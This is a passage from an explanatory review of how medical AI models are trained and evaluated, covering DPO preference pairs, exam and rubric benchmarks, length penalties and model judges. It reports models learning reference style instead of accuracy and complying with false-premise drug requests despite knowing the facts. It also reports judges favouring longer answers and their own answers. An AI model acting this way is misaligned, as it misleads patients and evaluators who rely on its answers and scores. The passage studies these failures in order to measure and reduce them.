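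An earlier stage of the same project used a cheaper source of preferences, treating Gemini Pro's note as the preferred answer and the model's own note as the rejected one. The researchers checked by hand that Gemini's notes were usually better. After training, the model's notes shared many more words with Gemini's, and the researchers saw fewer fabrications. However, the two sets of notes also differed in wording and length, and DPO cannot distinguish the differences that matter from those that don't.

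### A shortcut through style

In *Analyzing and Improving Fine-Grained Preference Optimization in Medical LVLMs*, Mohammadizadehsamakosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) studied preference optimization in large vision-language models (LVLMs) that answer questions about medical images. Expert comparisons are expensive, so developers often use an existing reference answer as the preferred one and the model's own answer as the rejected one. The reference answers tend to be short and structured, while the models usually write longer explanations.

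DPO's loss depends on $\beta(\Delta_w - \Delta_l)$, and each $\Delta$ is a sum over all the tokens in an answer:

$$\Delta_i = \sum_t \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x, y_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{i,t}\mid x, y_{i,<t})}$$

Here $x$ includes the image as well as the question. The researchers set $\beta$ to 0.1. Suppose two answers differ in 60 tokens of phrasing and in one decisive word, "left" or "right". If training shifts the log-probability of each of the 60 tokens by 0.1 in the favourable direction, the model's predicted chance of the preferred answer winning rises from 50% to about 65%. To get the same rise from the decisive word alone, training would have to multiply the odds of "left" against "right" by about 400, so the phrasing is much easier to learn.

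This happened when the researchers trained HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B, a medical model. It copied the length of the reference answers and became better at ranking the preferred answer above the rejected one, but its medical accuracy did not improve correspondingly. The researchers then kept DPO and changed only how they wrote the pairs. The table gives accuracy on two sets of questions about medical images, SLAKE and VQA-RAD. Closed questions have a fixed set of possible answers, such as yes or no, and open questions don't.

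| Preference pairs | SLAKE, closed | SLAKE, open | VQA-RAD, closed | VQA-RAD, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 70.3% | 47.5% | 68.6% | 40.5% |
| Reference preferred to the model's own answer | 73.6% | 47.8% | 70.9% | 38.9% |
| Both answers in the reference style | 80.8% | 52.4% | 73.6% | 44.2% |
| Both answers in the model's own style | 79.4% | 55.4% | 71.7% | 39.5% |

In the last row, the researchers built each pair of answers from the model's own answer. If it was wrong, they corrected only the wrong words and marked the corrected version as preferred. If it was right, they added a plausible error and marked the altered version as rejected. Either way, the two answers differed only in a few clinically decisive words.

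Training on pairs with mixed styles produced the lowest accuracy of the three methods on every test. It raised accuracy on closed questions by two or three points, but accuracy on open questions barely changed on one test and fell on the other. Matching the styles helped most on SLAKE, where accuracy rose by up to eight points even on open questions. On the open questions in VQA-RAD, the model trained on pairs in its own style was still slightly less accurate than before training.

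The evidence is in the image, so these scores measure something other than factual recall. The researchers froze the part of the network that processes images and trained only adapters in the language part, so the gains came from better use of visual information the model was already extracting, much as other training can improve access to stored facts.

Two examples show how a change in style can hide a change in content. Before preference training with DPO, HuatuoGPT-Vision answered one question about a chest X-ray with a paragraph describing lung consolidation that wasn't there. In response to another question, it correctly explained that the angles between the diaphragm and the ribs looked normal. After the training, it answered "No" to both questions. This corrected the first answer but made the second wrong, and neither included reasoning that a reader could check.

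Mohammadizadehsamakosh and colleagues propose a method that rewards only the words that differ between the two answers. To discourage confident answers without visual evidence, it also shows the model a copy of the image with noise over the relevant area and reverses the preference. Averaged over the two question sets and a test of writing X-ray reports, HuatuoGPT-Vision scored 61.2 before training, 64.5 after DPO and 69.7 after the new method. GPT-4o-mini graded the answers to the questions and also helped construct the pairs, so the exact size of the improvement on those questions is uncertain.

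To see how the reward for medical terms differed between training methods, they compared three trained models on the same X-ray reports and recorded which model had raised the probability of those terms the most. It was the DPO model on 14% of the correct reports and the model trained with the new method on 59%. By chance, each model would rank first on a third of the reports. This comparison only ranks the models and does not measure the absolute amount of reward DPO puts on medical terms.

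### Requests with a false premise

A model's style can keep it from stating what it knows, and so can a request that makes sense only if a false claim is true. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *When Helpfulness Backfires*, tested this with requests that wrongly treat equivalent drugs as different. For example, a user might ask for a leaflet telling patients on lithium to switch from Advil to ibuprofen because Advil is dangerous for them. Advil is a brand of ibuprofen, so the leaflet would recommend the same drug it warns against.

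Chen and colleagues tested five leading language models with illogical requests. The models had the knowledge to recognise that the requests were illogical, but all five initially complied at high rates, reaching 100% in some cases. The researchers attribute this to training that prioritises helpfulness over logical consistency. The experiment supports the claim that the models complied despite having the relevant knowledge, but showing that helpfulness training caused the behaviour would require comparing models before and after that training.

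With two changes, models rejected nearly all the illogical requests. The first was a prompt that gave the model explicit permission to reject a request and told it to recall the relevant facts first. The second was fine-tuning on illogical requests, after which the model was tested on kinds of request outside the training data.

A prompt can't add a drug fact to a model's weights, so the success of prompting indicates that the models already had the facts but didn't use them before complying. The fine-tuning result is compatible with this, since a model that learns to check one sort of premise may also check others. Training can also push the other way, as when warmth training makes models more likely to accept a user's wrong answer. A model could reject more false premises just by refusing more often, so a high rejection rate is useful only if the model still helps with sensible requests.

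### Medical models against general ones

Developers often promote medical models by their exam scores. Measuring what the medical training added requires comparing the model with the general model it came from, using equally good prompts for both. Many published comparisons don't do this. Wang and colleagues mention that Meditron, a version of Llama 2 with further pretraining on medical literature, beat GPT-3.5 on MedQA. Because GPT-3.5 belongs to a different family of models, this result doesn't show how much better Meditron was than Llama 2.

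Prompting alone can change a model's test score substantially. Flan-PaLM scored 60.3% on MedQA with an ordinary prompt with five examples. When Singhal and colleagues sampled 11 chains of reasoning and took the most common answer, the score rose to 67.6% with no further training. If a developer used this sampling method for a medical model but an ordinary prompt for a general model, the medical model could appear about seven points better even if both had the same medical knowledge.

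In a small but fair comparison in the same paper, separate from Med-PaLM, the researchers trained a soft prompt on medical exam questions and then used the better prompting procedure. The tuned model scored 67.2%, compared with 67.6% for Flan-PaLM without the tuning. A soft prompt is a very light form of training, so this doesn't rule out gains from heavier methods. By contrast, similar training on long answers changed clinicians' ratings substantially.

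General instruction tuning sometimes helped more than this medical tuning. It raised the smallest PaLM model's MedQA score from 25.7% to 35.4%, though the largest model gained only 1.4 points. The largest model improved far more on PubMedQA, from 55.0% to 79.0%. PubMedQA supplies a research abstract and asks for a yes, no or maybe, so much of that gain probably came from learning to read the abstract and answer in the required format.

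Medical text seems to help small models when it makes up most of their pretraining data. PubMedGPT, trained only on biomedical abstracts and papers, scored 50.3% on MedQA, while GPT-Neo, a general model of the same size, scored 33.3%. The two models differ in other ways, so the training text may not explain the whole gap. Flan-PaLM, a general model 200 times as large, easily beat both.

The kind of text used for further pretraining matters too. Wang and colleagues further pretrained Llama 2 on hospital discharge summaries before teaching it to write clinic notes. The model picked up the summaries' style and peculiarities but became worse at following instructions and invented more. Later training repaired most of the damage. Models with and without the extra pretraining then produced notes that were about equally similar to the reference notes, with each group ahead on one section. The similarity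 measure counts shared words, so a difference in medical accuracy might not show up in it. Wang and colleagues also note that hospital records may not contain much general medical knowledge, since they describe patients and don't explain diseases.

More recent results suggest that training for a specific task matters more than whether a model is labelled medical. Savage and colleagues found that training on a few thousand examples made both of their models much better at open-ended exam questions than they had been before. In the 2026 tests on medical images, the general model Qwen3-VL-4B averaged 63.2 without any added medical training. It beat three medical models with about 7 billion weights (HuatuoGPT-Vision at 61.2, Lingshu at 60.5 and QoQ-Med at 52.2) but scored lower than OctoMed (65.0), which is about the same size as those three, and the much larger MedGemma (66.6). These tests didn't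 compare the medical models with their own base models, so they can't show that medical training failed. After Mohammadizadehsamakosh and colleagues trained Qwen and HuatuoGPT-Vision with their new method, HuatuoGPT-Vision overtook Qwen, 69.7 to 67.4. HuatuoGPT-Vision may have gained knowledge from its earlier medical training that it used poorly at first, though its larger size could also explain the result.

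## How medical evaluations separate knowledge from presentation

The same medical training can raise a model's score sharply on one test and barely change it on another. In *KMed-31B Technical Report*, Heo, Han and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma-4-31B-IT, a general assistant, on exam questions, case reports and simulated consultations. On HealthBench Hard, where a model judge marks replies against physicians' criteria, the score of the version that reasons before answering rose from 23.8 to 51.5 points. On four sets of multiple-choice medical questions, no score changed by more than 0.26 points. The training may have taught the model more medicine or how to write better answers with the medicine it already knew. To tell which, we need to know what each kind of test can detect.

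### Exam questions, with and without options

A licensing-exam question describes a patient, asks for a diagnosis or the next step in treatment, and offers a few options. Because each question has an answer key, the score depends on what the model knows and whether it can retrieve that knowledge, and hardly at all on style. However, the listed options make retrieval unusually easy.

These questions have become too easy for the best models. Flan-PaLM's 67.6% on MedQA was a record in 2022, and Google's Med-PaLM 2 later reached 86.5%. In tests by Heo and colleagues, Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small general model, scored 94.27% before they gave it any medical training. In *InclusionMed* (2026), Nie, Tang and colleagues ran eight current models on eight medical benchmarks to decide which benchmarks were still worth using. They rejected a benchmark if the top three models all scored at least 85, or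 if the standard deviation across the eight models was 4 points or less. Three tests of medical knowledge were saturated, and the original HealthBench no longer separated the models well.

On a saturated test, an extra point may reflect new knowledge or a lucky guess on a badly written question. But saturation probably doesn't explain the flat exam scores in the KMed experiment. Qwen3.8-27B scored only 44% on MedXpertQA, one of the four tests, so the score should have had room to rise if training had taught the model a lot of medicine.

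Multiple-choice medical questions become harder when the answer options are removed. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender et al., 2026) cites an earlier finding that medical models' performance fell by 39.43% when they had to supply the answers themselves. Guessing explains some of a drop like this. A model that can recall 60% of the answers and guesses among four options on the rest will score 70% with the options and 60% without. The options may also help the model recall the answer, and graders may reject correct answers that are worded unexpectedly.

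Philipp and colleagues built a test from flashcards that German medical students use, each with one blank to fill. Five small or mid-sized models completed the cards, and ten physicians who could see the reference answers marked the results. Accuracy ranged from 17.8% to 66.0%. These figures understate how well the models would do on the whole collection, because the researchers drew four-fifths of the cards from those on which no model had matched the reference answer word for word.

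Fill-in-the-blank questions leave little room for tone or layout, so they are a fairly clean test of whether a model can recall a fact. They are a weaker test of whether the model has stored it, since a model that fills in the blank incorrectly may still recognise the right answer among four options. Asking the same question in both formats would help distinguish facts the model has trouble recalling from facts it has not stored.

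Even with such short answers, the physicians did not always agree. Their average agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.612. Kappa corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is how often two raters agree and $p_e$ is how often they would agree by chance. If chance agreement were 50%, a kappa of 0.612 would mean they agreed about 81% of the time. We should expect raters to agree less on a page of advice.

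### Blinded ratings

Clinicians can judge medical advice when no answer key exists. In the best-known early comparison, which Ayers and colleagues published in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2023, health professionals compared ChatGPT's answers to 195 questions from a Reddit forum with those physicians had posted there. They preferred ChatGPT's in 78.6% of evaluations. They rated 45.1% of its answers empathetic or very empathetic, compared with 4.6% of the physicians'. But ChatGPT's answers averaged 211 words and the physicians' 52, and the physicians were volunteers replying in their spare time. Because length, effort and tone all differed, the result is weak evidence of who knew more medicine.

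Guo, Lai and colleagues (2026) made a closer comparison in *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses*. Six senior diabetes clinicians in Britain answered patients' questions about 12 cases, each with a trace from a continuous glucose monitor. GPT-5.1 answered the same questions, using a prompt that included a summary of the trace and extracts from clinical guidance and other reference material. Three of the clinicians then rated each answer from 1 to 5 on six qualities. They were not told who had written it, and none rated their own answers.

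| Quality | GPT-5.1 | Clinicians | Estimated difference | Agreement between raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 4.37 | 3.30 | 1.06 | 0.324 |
| Actionability | 4.42 | 3.43 | 0.99 | 0.324 |
| Personalisation | 4.25 | 3.38 | 0.87 | 0.219 |
| Clarity | 4.44 | 3.73 | 0.71 | 0.214 |
| Clinical accuracy | 4.40 | 3.84 | 0.56 | 0.087 |
| Guideline adherence | 4.31 | 3.82 | 0.50 | 0.102 |

The last column is an intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the answers rather than between the raters. For accuracy it was under 9%, so one clinician's accuracy score barely predicts another's. This may be partly because most answers were accurate, which left raters few differences to agree on. Still, the model's lead was largest on empathy and actionability, which a reader can see on the page, and smallest on the two qualities that require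 checking the content. Raters also agreed most on empathy and actionability.

Length may again have affected the ratings, because the model's answers averaged 211 words and the clinicians' averaged 73. The clinicians had a suggested range of 150–250 words, but most didn't follow it. Guo and colleagues added word count to the statistical model for each quality and allowed its effect to differ between the clinicians and the language model. Word count did not significantly predict the overall score, and its effect differed between the two groups only for empathy. Among the clinicians' answers, each extra 100 words went with an empathy rating about 0.24 points lower, while the language model's answers showed no significant trend.

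This adjustment is limited evidence because most of the model's answers were much longer than most of the clinicians', so the regression has few answers of similar length to compare. One clinician's answers provide a better check because they averaged 191 words, close to the model's average. The model's answers scored higher than every clinician's, including this one's. Length alone therefore probably doesn't explain the difference, although this comparison uses only 24 of the clinician's answers.

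The prompt may explain some of GPT-5.1's lead in empathy. It instructed the model to be empathetic and non-judgemental, while the clinicians were asked to write in plain English as they would in routine practice. The blinding was also weak. When raters guessed who had written a text, they were right 87.5% of the time. Several raters had also co-written the paper.

Raters could also flag unsafe advice, and they marked 0.7% of ratings in each group as a major concern. But 20 of the 23 optional written comments were about the model's answers, and 13 of those concerned who qualifies for a class of diabetes drug under NHS rules. The average scores did not reveal this specific, correctable mistake.

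Ratings like these mostly measure an answer's content and presentation. They could reveal missing knowledge if raters noticed it, which is more likely when raters are asked separately about recall and omissions, as Med-PaLM's were. In this study, the prompt supplied much of the information, so we can learn little from the ratings about what knowledge GPT-5.1 had stored.

### Clinicians' choices

MedArena applies Arena's voting system to medicine. Clinicians ask the questions and vote on the answers. *MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,571 preferences from 357 clinicians, collected between March and November 2025. Only a third of the questions resembled the factual recall that exams test. Most of the others were about treatment, particular cases, paperwork or how to explain something to a patient.

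The preferred answers were longer, with a median of 4,386 characters against 3,804 for the others. Wu and colleagues then added length and formatting to the ranking model, much as Arena does for style control. Length no longer had a significant effect, but bold text and lists did. The coefficient for bold text was 0.631, so an answer with one standard deviation more bold text would win about 65% of the time against an otherwise equal one. The coefficient for lists was −0.399, so clinicians tended to prefer answers with fewer lists.

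On the general site in 2024, length had by far the largest effect, and layout had very little. Clinicians may have different tastes from the public. However, longer answers also tend to have more bold text and lists, and 1,571 votes is a small sample for separating their effects.

The ratings with and without style control had a correlation of 0.96, and Wu and colleagues conclude from this that style barely affects the rankings. But the ratings ranged from about 810 to 1,139, and with a range that wide, the correlation can be high even if models with similar ratings change places. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking fell from first place to third with style control, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 50 points but remained near the bottom. Most of the ratings have margins of error of 30 to 70 points, so neither change is certain. Still, the correction for style could matter a good deal to someone choosing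 among the leading models.

The clinicians could also explain their choices, and did so for 153 of them. About a third of these comments mentioned depth and detail, and about a fifth mentioned accuracy. When both answers are correct, a clinician has to choose on some ground other than accuracy, so these counts don't show that clinicians value detail more. The clinicians who left comments may also differ from the large majority who didn't.

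We don't know how carefully the clinicians checked the facts. Two answers of these lengths total about 1,300 words, which take about five minutes to read at an ordinary speed. The median vote took 55 seconds, and only a tenth took more than 5.5 minutes. An expert can sometimes find the decisive sentence quickly, but many voters must have skimmed. Wu and colleagues warn that a persuasive wrong answer could win. A MedArena vote thus reflects style, completeness and any errors the clinician noticed, and we can't tell how much each contributed.

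### Marking against a list

OpenAI released HealthBench, the best-known medical test that uses rubrics, in May 2025. It consists of 5,000 realistic health conversations. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, OpenAI built it with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries. The rubrics contain about 48,000 criteria, or nearly ten per conversation, according to The Decoder. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that each criterion has a positive or negative point value. GPT-4.1 is used to check which criteria a reply meets, and the score is the total points for those criteria divided by the maximum possible.

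For example, a grader could score three replies to the lithium question on an invented 30-point rubric. The blunt reply is "Avoid it. Ibuprofen can raise the level of lithium in your blood until it becomes toxic." The full reply adds more advice and a question. The relaxed reply is friendly and says a few days of ibuprofen is usually fine.

| Criterion | Points | Blunt | Full | Relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
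| Warns that ibuprofen can raise lithium to a toxic level | +10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Describes symptoms of toxicity that need urgent help | +7 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Asks whether the user has already taken any | +5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Suggests asking a pharmacist about other painkillers | +5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Uses language a patient can follow | +3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Says that a few days of ibuprofen is usually fine | −9 | 0 | 0 | −9 |
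| **Score** | | **43%** | **100%** | **−20%** |

The blunt and full replies are 57 points apart, although neither contains a mistake. The model that produced the blunt reply may have learned the symptoms of lithium toxicity but left them out. A rubric score measures what a reply includes, so a low score can mean that the model lacks the knowledge, fails to retrieve it, or tends to be brief. An examiner could find out which by asking a direct question about each missed criterion.

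This probably explains most of the contrast between KMed's exam and HealthBench results. Heo and colleagues broke down the HealthBench Hard scores of the version that answers without reasoning first, which improved from 22.95 to 41.87 overall:

| Type of criterion | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Context awareness | 8.95 | 36.22 |
| Completeness | 21.41 | 45.79 |
| Accuracy | 34.90 | 43.98 |
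| Instruction following | 55.37 | 58.80 |
| Communication quality | 72.95 | 69.79 |

The largest gains came from taking account of the user's situation and covering more of what the physicians wanted. The training examples encouraged both. The developers had asked the model that wrote the examples to identify missing information, ask focused questions and check the premises of a request. The improvement in accuracy is harder to interpret, because an accuracy criterion may reward a particular true statement, which a fuller answer is more likely to include. Communication quality fell slightly, so better presentation in the everyday sense can't explain the result.

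Training a model to hold better consultations can also lower its exam scores. SFT on the consultations alone lowered the same model's MedXpertQA score by 5.61 points, and reinforcement learning on all the tasks together recovered only 2.33 of those points. Both HealthBench and the exams were needed to detect the improvement in consultations and the loss in exam scores. Heo and colleagues avoided the loss by training separate specialist models and then training the final model to match them. The final model scored between 0.17 and 2.49 points higher than the original on the four exams.

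### The price of a longer answer

Because most criteria reward including something, a model can raise its score by including more. OpenAI's HealthBench Professional (2026), a set of 525 conversations drawn from clinicians' own use of chatbots, therefore charges for length. It deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000:

$$S_{\text{adjusted}} = S - 1.47 \times \frac{L - 2000}{500}$$

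Here $S$ is the ordinary score out of 100 and $L$ is the length in characters. If the full reply about lithium were 3,000 characters long, its score would drop from 100 to about 97.

The penalty is small compared with the gain from meeting another criterion. Asking whether the user has already taken ibuprofen is worth 5 of the 30 points, or nearly 17 on the 100-point scale. Under the formula, that would offset the penalty for about 5,700 extra characters. The penalty therefore discourages padding that meets no criteria, but a model can still raise its score with long answers that cover every possible point.

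It can nevertheless change which training method looks better. Heo and colleagues compared two ways of turning a rubric into a reward. In one, the judge marked each criterion separately and added up the points. In the other, it read the whole rubric and gave a single overall score. These are the results on HealthBench Professional after 200 training steps:

| Reward | Ordinary score | Adjusted for length |
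|---|---|---|
| Points for each criterion | 68.30 | 44.57 |
| One overall score | 64.07 | 53.45 |

A deduction of almost 24 points implies answers averaging about 10,000 characters, compared with about 5,600 for the other method. Near the end of training, the longer answers also met more of the rubric's positive criteria, 89.6% versus 72.9%. Heo and colleagues, who chose to use an overall score, suggest that a judge giving one stops raising it once further details no longer matter, whereas awarding points separately always rewards one more detail.

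Some published scores suggest that adjusting for length can raise the scores of short answers. The top entry on LLMReference's *HealthBench* results page comes from OpenAI's system card for a preview of GPT-5.6. The model's answers averaged 1,764 characters, and it scored 55.6 on the original HealthBench before adjustment and apparently 57.0 after it.

For newer models, Nie and colleagues report length-adjusted scores on HealthBench Professional by medical specialty. In internal medicine, GPT-6 Astra scored 65.0 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 63.6. Yet without the length adjustment, Opus met more of the criteria for accuracy (77.4% against 75.6%, weighted by points) and completeness (84.2% against 73.9%). Shorter answers may have helped Astra, though it also did better on some other kinds of criteria, including asking for information. Which model gives better medical advice may therefore depend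 partly on how much a reader minds extra text.

*MDIA* (2026), which tests a diagnostic system built from several cooperating models, criticises the length penalty on medical grounds. In its data, valid clinical answers often ran to 2,000–3,000 characters, so the penalty starts at a length that a thorough answer may need. The system's answers averaged 4,383 characters before the developers told it to be briefer. Its score then rose with GPT-5.4 as the judge but fell with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The paper proposes that clinicians should establish how quality varies with length, and that references should not count towards the limit if they help a reader check the answer.

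### When length is substance

Model judges seem to reward length even when nobody asks them to. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practising US physicians and then judge all the answers. Each judge scored every answer from 0 to 5 on accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness, and ranked the eight answers to each question. The researchers compared how the same judge rated different answers to the same question, allowing for which model wrote each answer and where it appeared in the list. An answer twice as long tended to rank 1.31 places higher and have a rubric score 0.59 higher.

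Some of this must be legitimate, because completeness is one of the criteria and longer answers usually cover more. But if the 0.59 refers to the average of the five scores, as the paper's measure of scoring bias does, completeness alone would have to rise by almost 3 points out of 5 to produce it. The answers already averaged between 3.3 and 4.6 per criterion, too high for a rise that large, so the judges probably gave longer answers higher scores on other criteria too. Those higher scores could be fair if the extra text cited good sources, or the judges may have thought answers were more accurate because they looked thorough. Scores for each criterion at different lengths would help to settle this.

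Ansari and colleagues cite a more direct test by Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues, who paired long answers with unrelated questions and found that the answers still received high scores. The answers can't have been useful for those questions, so at least some judges reward length itself.

Extra length is substance if it adds something true that the patient or doctor needs. The list of toxic symptoms in the lithium reply would qualify, but a second paragraph explaining that medicines can interact would not. An evaluator could test this by deleting a passage and asking clinicians whether the reader had lost anything. Neither a fixed penalty per character nor a statistical adjustment for length can separate substance from padding. If models write more when they have more to say, both methods will remove some real quality along with the padding.

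### Judges that prefer their own answers

Model judges also favour answers that they wrote themselves. To measure this without rewarding a model for writing well, Ansari and colleagues compared how different judges ranked the same answer. For each answer, they calculated

$$\text{bias} = \bar{r}_{\text{others}} - r_{\text{own}}$$

where $r_{\text{own}}$ is the rank that the model gives its own answer, with 1 the best, and $\bar{r}_{\text{others}}$ is the average of the ranks that the other judges give it. If the other judges place an answer fourth on average and its author places it second, the bias is 2. A strong answer gains no advantage from being strong, because every judge is ranking the same text.

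All eight judges were biased towards their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. The bias was largest for GPT-5.6 Sol, at 2.94 places out of a possible 7, and smallest for Qwen 3.8 27B, at 0.32. Counting how often a judge ranked itself above a competitor would have been misleading. Claude Opus 5 ranked itself higher 99.4% of the time, but the other judges also ranked it first overall, and its bias was only 0.97 places.

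The judges didn't know who had written the answers, and revealing the names slightly reduced the bias. Removing the five criteria left the bias about the same, at 1.26 places on a sample of 100 questions. The judges were presumably responding to something in the text, such as a familiar style or way of reasoning. In that case, style can affect a medical score even if no criterion mentions it.

Precise criteria may slightly reduce judges' bias toward their own answers. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that judges also scored their own answers too highly on HealthBench. The bias was worse for negative criteria, which penalise dangerous advice, and comparatively small for criteria about following instructions, which are easier to verify. The Llama models showed no strong bias of this kind.

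Judge bias matters for the published rankings because GPT-5.4 judges HealthBench Professional, and OpenAI's models do well on it. Ansari and colleagues did not test GPT-5.4, but the two GPT models they tested had the largest biases, and judges also favoured answers from their own model family. On PhysicianBench, which tests work with electronic health records, Nie and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra passed 46% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 61%. This gap does not prove that the judge favoured Astra on HealthBench Professional, because the tasks are too different. A better check would be to have judges from several companies mark the same answers.

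Comparing the judges with physicians would also help. Ansari and colleagues published before finishing their physician review, so their study shows that judges disagree with one another, but not which of them is right. On the German flashcards, where the answers are short, the best model judge came close to the physicians' level of agreement (a kappa of 0.694, against 0.709 for a physician compared with the rest of the panel). But four of the five models that judged their own answers rated them too generously. Physicians declined to judge more often when questions seemed harder, while seven of the nine model judges, which could also decline, did so in about 0.5% of cases or fewer.

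### Putting people in the conversation

None of these tests shows whether a patient would end up better informed. None of the five benchmarks that Nie and colleagues kept is mainly about helping patients and the public. Bean and colleagues at Oxford studied that question directly in a randomised trial, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026. They gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios written by doctors and asked what condition might be responsible and what to do about it, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home.

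Given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. Participants who used the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group on either measure.

The models had the relevant knowledge, since they could use it when given the whole scenario, but some of it didn't reach users. People often left out details that a doctor would have asked about. The models mentioned a relevant condition in well over half of the conversations, but users often failed to pick it out from the other suggestions. Small differences in wording could also change the advice. Two people described similar symptoms of a bleed around the brain, and one was told to lie down in a dark room while the other was told to get emergency care.

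An exam can't detect any of these failures, because it supplies every relevant detail and requires only one answer. Graders using a rubric can detect a missing question or a confusing list, but only in a conversation that someone else has already written. Current models are still weak at asking for missing details. On HealthBench Professional, the ten leading models in Nie and colleagues' tests met a median of 66.1% of the criteria for gathering and clarifying information, the lowest median among the eight types of criteria.

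The trial compared finished assistants without varying their training, so it can't show whether post-training caused the loss. Assistants may answer too soon because raters prefer immediate answers over clarifying questions, but people also leave out important details when they talk to doctors. KMed's gains in context awareness suggest that training can make a model request more information. Heo and colleagues tested their model only on benchmarks, so it is unknown whether this would help real users. A trial could test this by giving members of the public the same model before and after such training.
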